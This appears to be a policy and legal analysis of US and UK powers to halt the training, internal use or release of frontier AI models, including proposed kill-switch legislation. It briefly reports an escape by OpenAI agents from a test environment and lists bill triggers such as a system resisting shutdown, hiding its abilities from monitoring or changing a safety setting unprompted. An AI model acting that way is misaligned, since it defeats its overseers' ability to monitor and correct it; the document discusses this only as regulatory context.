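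OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent names to the government, which gave feedback on them. OpenAI cooperated even though it had concluded that Sol was below its own "critical" threshold for hacking, but it objected to the process becoming the "long-term default". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

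No one can know whether OpenAI would have agreed without seeing what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, though Kessler's remark about tools suggests that officials expect that example to make companies cooperate. The arrangement went further than an export order lawfully could, because it restricted which American organisations could use the model. Neither export law nor the executive order of 2 June, which disclaimed mandatory licensing, gives the Commerce Department general authority over sales between American companies. Supporters of existing powers can fairly count the GPT-5.6 preview as a practical success, but it depended on OpenAI's consent, and a company with less to lose might refuse.

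### What the export power cannot reach

Training is the largest gap. The export statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It also covers some activities of "US persons", who include American citizens and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) lists these activities, which concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services. An American company that trains a general-purpose model in the United States with American staff is doing none of these things, however dangerous the model may turn out to be.

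Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a licence requirement could still slow a training project by keeping them away from the weights. But the burden would depend on the nationality of a company's staff, not on the danger of its model. A developer could continue training with citizens and permanent residents, who could also keep using the finished model inside the company.

The government's power over release to the American public is also weaker than it appeared in June. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in the United States only because it could not verify its users' nationality. A developer that could do so could comply with an identical order and keep selling to Americans, including any who intended to misuse the model. Companies now have a good commercial reason to build such checks, so the next order may cause much less disruption but also provide much less protection.

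BIS could fix some of these defects without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that, once the government settles on technical criteria, the bureau could publish a control in an existing holding category for new technologies, so that every developer would know which models concerned officials. The Remote Access Security Act would address the argument over prompts. Neither change would let the department stop an American company from training or using a model in the United States.

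## Other United States powers that might reach training or deployment

Export law barely applies to an American company that trains a model in the United States. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed other federal laws for the Institute for Law & AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They examined whether the government could track and license AI chips, training runs and releases without new legislation. Their short answer was "no", even though they deliberately included powers that were unlikely to apply.

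According to a finding in S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from frontier models. The finding carries limited weight because it only records testimony and Congress never passed the bill.

Since the survey appeared in July 2024, President Trump has ended the mandatory reporting that President Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act. In 2026 his administration used procurement law and then export law against a frontier developer.

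| Power | Who may act | What they must first find | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | President, through Commerce | The information helps to administer the Act | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only |
| Defense Production Act, title I | President, mainly through Commerce | The order promotes national defence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if hosted |
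| Emergency economic powers | President | An emergency arising substantially abroad | Only with a foreign interest | Only with a foreign interest | Foreign customers, with exceptions |
| Supply-chain rules, Executive Order 13873 | Commerce Secretary | A foreign adversary's technology poses an undue risk | No | No, for American models | Foreign adversaries' models |
| Chip and cloud controls | Commerce | Depends on the rule | Mainly abroad | Mainly abroad | No |
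| Communications Act, section 606(c) | President | War or emergency, and a security need | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Contract conditions | President | A close link to efficient purchasing | Contractors only | Contractors only | Contractors only |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Head of an agency | Exclusion is necessary to reduce a security risk | No | No | Government work only |
| Atomic Energy Act | Energy Department, Attorney General | Someone is about to disclose weapons data | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
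| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Attorney General | Someone is knowingly assisting a weapons effort | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. It has since widened the definition of national defence several times, and the term now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have made the Act a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. A president who used the Act to stop a training run would also rely on its broad scope.

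#### Information gathering

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and inspect premises, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president does not have to declare an emergency. The Commerce Department holds this power by delegation. It could ask about a training run, a model in internal use or a planned release, but it could not use section 705 to stop any of them.

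Critics of Biden's reporting order argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues find this unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. They have more sympathy for the objection that Commerce normally uses section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry. Biden's order required reports indefinitely, and Commerce had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

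Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Rival developers that want to stop training could use such an agreement to pause together, which might otherwise look like a cartel.

#### Priorities and allocations

Title I comes closer to a power to stop training or deployment. It lets the president make companies perform some contracts before others, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate to promote national defence. The Commerce Department exercises both powers for most industrial goods and services.

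Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to build a partial licensing system on title I. Officials could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or could order other developers to prioritise different work over dangerous models. More crudely, the government could give its own contract for computing time the highest priority rating, so that a cloud company had to fulfil it before a developer's training run. The government would have to pay for that time, and the developer might find another data centre.

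Any of these would be an extremely aggressive use of the Act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government mostly used title I to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. The survey reports no use of the allocations power since the Cold War, but it omits an April 2020 order in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. That order is a precedent for using the power to forbid something. However, its purpose was to relieve a shortage, whereas the purpose of halting a training run would not be to save the chips for other users.

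Congress has also restricted the use of title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. This restriction would apply to a scheme to ration chips across the industry, but might not apply to an order to one developer.

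#### Whether the powers are still in force

Congress renewed the Act in 2019 for six years, so section 705 and most of title I were due to expire in September 2025. Officials have continued to rely on the Act since then. In February 2026 the Pentagon raised it in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). In November the Pentagon and Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, which Newsroom America lists under the Act. This suggests that Congress has extended the powers, but a developer that received an order would want to check the new expiry date.

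### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that arises wholly or substantially abroad, the president can "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national.

An American developer that trains a model and uses it internally may have no foreign counterparty. The government could point to the developer's foreign investors and cite a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze an Illinois charity's assets because the charity held them for the benefit of foreigners. But a minority shareholder does not own a company's servers, and the government would have difficulty arguing that a danger created in a California laboratory came substantially from abroad.

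The statute is more useful for restricting cross-border sales. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the president could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign developers to follow safety measures before selling in the United States.

Even then, IEEPA does not let the president restrict personal communications or "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because its users shared such materials. A chatbot's answers arguably qualify too, and Legion LegalTech argues this in its suit over the June export order, according to the Harvard Law Review. Model weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that a computer can use but a person cannot read.

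#### Supply-chain rules

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA in 2019. It lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit the purchase, import or use of information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control, if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 Commerce used the resulting rules to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans.

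Officials could probably do the same to a Chinese developer's hosted model, although they would again have to deal with the exception for informational materials. The rules would be much less effective against published weights that Americans had already downloaded. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor basis for the restrictions on Fable 5 because it targets imports from adversaries, not American exports. It is an even worse basis for stopping an American company from training a model in the United States.

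### Chips and cloud computing

Frontier training needs very large numbers of advanced chips, so control over chips gives a government some control over training. In August 2022 Commerce told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send certain chips to China and Russia, and it issued broader rules that October. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling to China, and a year later Commerce restricted the modified chips too.

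These controls limit training abroad. An American developer needs no export licence to install the same chips in Texas, though it might need one for a data centre overseas.

Foreign developers can also rent chips from American cloud companies. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have required those companies to verify their foreign customers and report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a model useful for hacking. The rule would not have covered American customers. President Trump later revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed Commerce to require the training reports.

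The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule went further, limiting chip exports to particular countries and creating a new control category for model weights. The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review. It too was an export rule and would not have restricted domestic training.

### Closing equipment in an emergency

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of certain devices during a war or a proclaimed national emergency. The devices must emit electromagnetic radiation within a broad range of frequencies and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress adopted this wording in the early 1950s to keep enemy aircraft from navigating by American signals.

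Many modern computers technically fit the description, but Bullock and colleagues point out that some servers used for training may not, because they communicate through fibre-optic cable. A judge would also have to accept that Congress meant an old rule about navigation to cover AI data centres, which seems unlikely.

### Government purchasing

The president can attach conditions to federal contracts if those conditions are closely enough connected to economical and efficient purchasing. Courts have often applied this test leniently, though several blocked President Biden's requirement that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19. Bullock and colleagues suggest a standard clause that would prohibit contractors from publishing a sufficiently advanced model before a safety review. Such a clause could also cover training and internal deployment, and bar contractors from dealing with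 companies that did not comply.

A developer could escape these conditions by giving up federal business. Congress may also prefer milder measures. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and voluntary guidance.

#### The exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its model, Claude. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused two days later. Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March his department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's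 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. To exclude a supplier, an agency head must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but in an urgent case the agency can act first.

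In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September. They reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the department could not be sure Claude would work as intended in a military operation. They rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the department had acted over the company's refusal of a contract term, not its support for AI regulation.

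The August ruling that found illegal retaliation against Anthropic concerned a separate designation with a different legal basis. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

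Even if the decision stands, it gives officials little power over a dangerous model. The exclusion applies to the department's own systems and to contractors' work for it, and Anthropic still released new models to the public in June. The statutory definition also concerns manipulation by a person, so it would not easily cover a model that broke into systems without anyone intending it to.

### Laws on weapons

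The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to disclose "Restricted Data" if they have reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. A capable model might work out such data from public sources. The Energy Department could in theory require a permit for models that failed a stated test, and the Attorney General can ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

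A developer would probably argue that the permit rule is an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and that the developer had no reason to expect anyone to misuse the model. In the government's best-known attempt to use the Act against a publisher, a judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could review the decision.

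Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly develop a biological or chemical weapon, or to knowingly help certain others do so. The government can sue for an injunction before anyone uses the weapon, and the chemical weapons statute also allows an injunction against "preparation". These laws could clearly apply to a company that trained a model in order to make such a weapon.

The word "knowingly" is the main difficulty for a general-purpose model. A developer may know that its model could help a terrorist without knowing that it is helping one. The government's case would be stronger if the developer released the model without safeguards after its own tests had shown the danger. Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for such a suit. Training and internal use are even harder to reach, because there may be nobody for the developer to assist until outsiders have access.

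### The closest existing power to a halt

The allocations power in title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest to halting a domestic training run. It requires no foreign customer, federal contract or criminal intent, and a data centre is a "facility" in the ordinary sense. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act would let the President shut down equipment more directly, but only if a court agreed that AI servers were navigational aids.

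The president could order the operator of a named computing cluster to stop a particular run and reserve the capacity for defence work. If the operator refused, the government could ask a federal court for an injunction. The criminal penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which might deter an executive more than the company.

The government would have to show that its order promoted national defence, and a judge might well conclude that it was using a law about supplies to regulate AI safety. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly on matters of great importance, would make the order harder to defend. A court would probably be more willing to accept a short order during an ongoing cyberattack than a standing ban based on test results. Title I might therefore delay one training run in a crisis, if Congress has kept it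 in force, but it is a weak basis for a lasting prohibition.

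## United Kingdom powers that might reach training or deployment

British ministers cannot ordinarily order a company to stop training a frontier model or postpone its release. They can block takeovers, restrict exports and, in a serious enough emergency, make temporary law on almost any subject. That emergency power is broader than the US president's powers under the Defense Production Act, but strict conditions apply, and each set of regulations lapses within 30 days.

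In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called the existing law on AI "patchy and confused". Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also found that the law does not target the companies that create AI systems. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but that finding applies equally to frontier safety.

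| Law | Trigger | Power | Highest penalty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset, creating a security risk | Block, freeze or set conditions on the deal | Five years in prison; £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover | High Court, normally within 28 days |
| Export Control Act 2002 | Controlled goods, software or technology leaves the UK | Require a licence | Ten years in prison | High Court |
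| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency threatens serious damage in the UK | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do | Three months in prison and a fine | Parliament within seven days; High Court |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | A compromised system threatens national security | Directions to regulated companies | As introduced, £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | High Court |
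| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Work creates a risk of serious injury | Prohibition notice from an inspector | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine | Employment tribunal |

### Takeovers and licences

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers step in when someone gains control of a company or asset in a way that could endanger national security. AI is one of the sectors in which a buyer must get approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes. The original 2021 regulations define the AI sector quite narrowly, as work on identifying or tracking people, objects and events, on advanced robotics and on cyber security. Most frontier developers would probably qualify through their cyber security work, and a minister can "call in" deals outside the listed sectors anyway.

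After a call-in, an interim order can freeze the deal while officials assess it, which usually takes up to 30 working days, with a possible 45 more. A final order can block the deal, undo it or attach conditions. The minister must be satisfied that the deal creates a risk and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

The Act applies only to acquisitions, and a company that trains and releases its own model has neither acquired anything nor been acquired. The risk must also come from the change of control, so a minister could not use an unrelated share purchase to justify rewriting a developer's safety policy. The Act goes back only to November 2020, so it does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory.

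A minister's best argument would be that the model itself is an asset. The Act counts software, algorithms and trade secrets as assets, and a person can gain control of one by acquiring a right to use it. In July 2022, in the first deal they blocked under the Act, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A minister might therefore be able to stop a developer from licensing its weights to a particular business.

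Ordinary subscriptions are a much less promising target because a customer of a hosted model has little control over the software. The minister would also have to show that this customer's purchase created the risk, and the Act excludes most things that individuals buy outside their work.

### Exports

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict exports of goods and transfers of technology. Its definition of technology includes information contained in software, which probably covers model weights. Ministers can use these powers for stated purposes, including protecting national security and preventing terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

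The detailed rules are in the Export Control Order 2008 and in lists of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) that the UK inherited from the European Union. The lists cover some software specially designed for breaking into computers, but they have no entry for general-purpose models as such. A minister could add one by a new order.

Officials can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item because the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. This power is the nearest British equivalent of the is-informed letter that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June. It would suit a case where a developer was about to send weights to a suspicious buyer, but it fits a general release badly, since hardly any customers would have such a purpose.

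British export law mostly depends on where technology is going, whereas the American deemed-export rule depends on who receives it. As an exception, British law covers some transfers inside the UK when the supplier knows that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad. Unless that exception applied, a British version of the June letter would not have covered foreign staff and customers in the UK. A developer could have complied by cutting off users overseas, without shutting down the service for everyone in Britain.

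Under section 8 of the Act, a control order may restrict people from making information generally available to the public only if the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to. A minister who wanted to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights would have to meet that test, perhaps with evidence from AISI that the model could help people make weapons.

Even a well-drafted order would not restrict training or stop a developer from selling the model to customers in Britain, who might include the people the minister was worried about.

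### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the strongest existing basis for a direct order to halt training or release. It lets the King, in practice on ministers' advice, make emergency regulations by Order in Council. A senior minister can make them alone if arranging an Order would cause serious delay. The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could, with a few exceptions such as banning strikes or amending the Human Rights Act. They can prohibit activities and confiscate property, so ministers could in principle forbid a training run and seize the servers.

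Four conditions have to hold:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it.
3. The need is urgent.
4. Existing law might not be effective enough, or relying on it would risk serious delay.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to the security of the UK. Damage to human welfare can include deaths, damage to property, and disruption to energy, communications or health services.

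An AI system that was already breaking into hospital networks would easily qualify as an emergency. A model that might help a skilled chemist make a weapon within a year probably would not, because ministers would struggle to identify an emergency that was about to occur. They would find it even harder to justify restricting training, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

Regulations lapse within 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. Ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold. Parliament can also amend the regulations, which it cannot do with most secondary legislation. The maximum penalty of three months in prison is light for ignoring an order of this importance, although confiscation might worry a developer more.

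Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on public health law and a new Act instead, and a government with at least a day to act might well do the same for AI. In April 2025 Parliament sat on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, after what the Prime Minister's Office describes as the owner of British Steel putting steelmaking there "in serious jeopardy". The Act let a minister direct companies in a single industry. Officials would need to draft a similar AI bill before a crisis, because describing what the minister may stop is the hard part.

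### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

This bill has almost passed through Parliament. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill gives ministers no powers until the two Houses agree and the King gives Royal Assent. Even then, it will come into force in phases, and many of its measures will need secondary legislation, according to the trade body ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*.

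The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect their computer systems. The full title in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) limits the bill to systems that people use or rely on for "essential activities". In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister describes the scope as "tight" because the bill concentrates on services whose failure could threaten lives.

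#### Powers of direction

Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives the Secretary of State new national security powers to issue directions, MPs heard (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*). Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's guide, suggests that a direction could require closer monitoring or temporarily cut a network off. Under the Bill as introduced, the Secretary of State could issue a direction only if a compromise of a regulated system, or the threat of one, put national security at risk, and only if the direction was necessary and proportionate.

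Cutting off a network could stop a training run if the network belonged to the data centre running it. But the power is meant to protect the data centre's systems, and a model can be dangerous without compromising the computers that train it. The power would fit better if a model broke out of its test environment and interfered with the data centre, which is no longer far-fetched after the OpenAI agents' escape in July.

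#### Data centres and developers

The bill covers large data centres. As introduced, it set the threshold at one megawatt of electrical power that a site can supply to its computers, or ten megawatts for a company that runs a data centre only for itself. Frontier training uses far more than that, so any British site capable of it would almost certainly count. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, add smaller data centres whose failure would significantly affect the country, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

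A developer could fall within the bill by running a large data centre in Britain, or perhaps by offering a service that counts as cloud computing, but not merely by making frontier models. A regulator could also designate it as a critical supplier. According to the law firm DLA Piper, regulators will be able to designate suppliers whose disruption could significantly affect an essential or digital service, and those suppliers will then have security and reporting duties. Smith argues that a developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company used its model, even an open-weight one.

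Under that route, a developer would come under the bill because an important customer depended on its model. A new model has no customers, so a frontier model could be most dangerous before the law applied to its developer.

#### The October amendment

On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risk across organisations and learning from incidents. The government proposed its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI incidents and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

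Smith reads the same amendment as much more intrusive, allowing ministers to require developers to test their models and to impose sanctions on those that refuse. The two accounts are compatible, since an official who investigates an incident may need to inspect a model. But neither mentions a power to withdraw a model, which is different from a duty to test one. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September ministers had also been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

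Smith worries that more regulation will make developers avoid Britain. She cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. This is better evidence than Reynolds offered for the same concern, but it also suggests that British rules have had a fairly small effect on releases so far. Compulsory testing could increase that effect.

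An MP had already proposed something closer to a stop power. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) defined an emergency as a case where an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important system. Because the compromise had to have already occurred, the proposal would not have covered a model that was only about to go on sale. The government later rejected a legal kill switch.

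### Laws aimed at particular uses and harms

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search services and services on which users share content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to have a service blocked in the UK. These powers are strong, but they enforce duties about illegal content and the protection of children. A provider could meet all of those duties while offering a chatbot that is very good at hacking. The Act also does not regulate training.

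The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from products on the British market. A product must be a tangible item, though the regulations can cover the software inside it. Ministers could therefore regulate the AI in a household robot but not a model that people use over the internet. Older product safety rules, which let authorities recall dangerous consumer goods, have much the same limitation.

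Data protection law could in theory stop training. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. In 2023 Italy's regulator used similar law against OpenAI, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. However, the Commissioner has to find a breach concerning personal data, so could not use these powers to stop a developer that handled such data lawfully from training a model to design pathogens.

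#### Health and safety

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which gets little attention in this debate, requires employers to avoid exposing the public to risks from their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector who thinks an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can issue a notice prohibiting it, with immediate effect if necessary. An appeal does not automatically suspend the notice.

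Courts have applied the Act well beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man. Using it against a frontier model would still extend it considerably. The developer would argue that any injury depended on what criminals later did with the model, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would rely on another body's tests. A minister also cannot order the HSE to take enforcement action in a particular case.

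#### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The Regulating for Growth Bill would, if anything, make an inspector slightly more hesitant to act. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would give leading regulators, including the HSE, a stronger duty to consider economic growth and let ministers issue "strategic steers" about what growth means in each field. The government says safety would remain a core duty.

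The bill would also let ministers temporarily relax or suspend existing laws so that companies can try out new products under supervision, an arrangement officials call a sandbox. If a trial succeeded, ministers could quickly make the change permanent. The government is considering sandboxes for AI products that several sectors could use. A sandbox might help a company with a medical AI system, because medical devices already have detailed rules. It would change little for a frontier developer, because no licensing rule applies to frontier developers, and it would not give any official the power to stop a model.

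### A refusal in London

Suppose that in early December 2026 an American developer with a research office in London plans to release a hosted model the next day. The model's weights and servers are in the United States. AISI, which has no statutory powers, reports that the model can break into the software that British hospitals use. Ministers ask for a delay and the developer refuses.

The London office gives officials somebody to serve with an order, but most of the powers have nothing to act on:

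- **National Security and Investment Act:** A minister could freeze a pending deal to license the weights to a particular business. The general release would go ahead.
- **Export Control Act:** Nothing is leaving the UK. If the London staff held a copy of the weights, a new control could stop them from sending it abroad, but the American servers would keep running.
- **Cyber Security and Resilience Bill:** It is not yet law, so ministers can give no directions under it.
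- **Online safety, product safety and data protection law:** AISI's report does not show a breach of any of them.
- **Health and Safety at Work Act:** An inspector could try to prohibit work on the model in the London office. This might delay the release if those staff were essential to it.
- **Civil Contingencies Act:** Ministers could make regulations that forbid the company to supply the model in the UK and require internet providers to block it.

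The danger to hospitals makes the last option plausible, because disruption to health services can amount to an emergency. Ministers would still need evidence that attacks were about to follow the release, not just that the model made them possible. A British block would also do little to protect the hospitals from attackers abroad, an objection the government itself raised to a kill switch.

In practice, ministers would probably ask the US government to act. In June, the US Commerce Department took two models offline within hours, though its authority to do so was doubtful. Narayan said in October that the UK government had kept AISI's early access to the most powerful models by working closely with the laboratories and the US government, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

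Ministers would have much more power if the developer kept its weights and servers in Britain. Emergency regulations could then forbid the company to release the model anywhere, and officials could seize the equipment if it disobeyed. If the developer planned to publish the weights, ministers would have to make the regulations before publication, because afterwards they could only forbid people in Britain to use or share copies.

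## The view that governments need a new power to stop dangerous models

Supporters of a new stop power accept that officials may need to halt a model within hours, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, but object that the department had to stretch an export statute to do it. They want legislatures to create the power openly, in a statute that specifies when an official can use it, what evidence the official must produce, when an order expires and who hears an appeal. Anthropic, OpenAI and several think tanks have asked for versions of this.

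### The case for writing the power into a statute

The simplest argument is that officials in both countries lack a reliable power to stop domestic training or internal deployment, and that voluntary commitments and disclosure duties are no substitute for one.

A statute would also restrain officials. Maldonado wrote *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation. She points out that the government presented its evidence against Anthropic's models verbally and then settled the dispute through private letters, leaving no public standard for what had triggered the order or what would satisfy the government next time. She expects businesses to pay for backup suppliers and hesitate before using American models in critical work. Developers may also become less open about flaws if disclosing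 them could lead to a shutdown.

Maldonado's alternative resembles the way software companies handle security flaws. The government would privately tell the developer about a flaw and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed, and would start with partial measures, such as blocking the model from writing attack code or limiting it to vetted customers. They would have to try these measures before shutting a model down worldwide, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe.

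Attackers might exploit the flaw during the repair period. Both bills now before Congress address this by letting an order take effect before the developer can respond. The administration could adopt Maldonado's procedure without Congress, as she acknowledges, but the next administration could drop it just as easily.

### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the government a power to stop dangerous models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make this power part of a wider system of disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much shorter and would also require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Neither bill has become law.

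| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Companies covered | Any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Companies that offer a system built with over $100 million of computing and earned at least $500 million from it the previous year |
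| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident that has already occurred |
| Who issues the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated |
| Training | Yes, with some doubt about unfinished runs | Not clearly |
| Internal use | Yes | Arguable |
| Appeal to officials | Decision within 30 days of a request | Decision within five days |
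| Court review | After a final order | Immediately |
| Highest penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day |
| State law | Displaces some state duties on developers | No general pre-emption |

#### What would trigger an order

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. Both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

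The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" may be a less strict limit than it sounds. Under that wording, a present risk is enough even if the harm would come later. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year arguably presents the risk today. The Commerce Department would probably favour this reading, which would give the Secretary very wide discretion. A judge might object that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something.

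Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This could be a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or escaping control. It could also be unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because officials could not act against a dangerous system that had no past incidents. It is also broader in one respect, because a system loses control under the bill if it pursues, outside testing, any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that changed a safety setting without being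 told to could qualify even if it did no damage, although the order would have to be proportionate.

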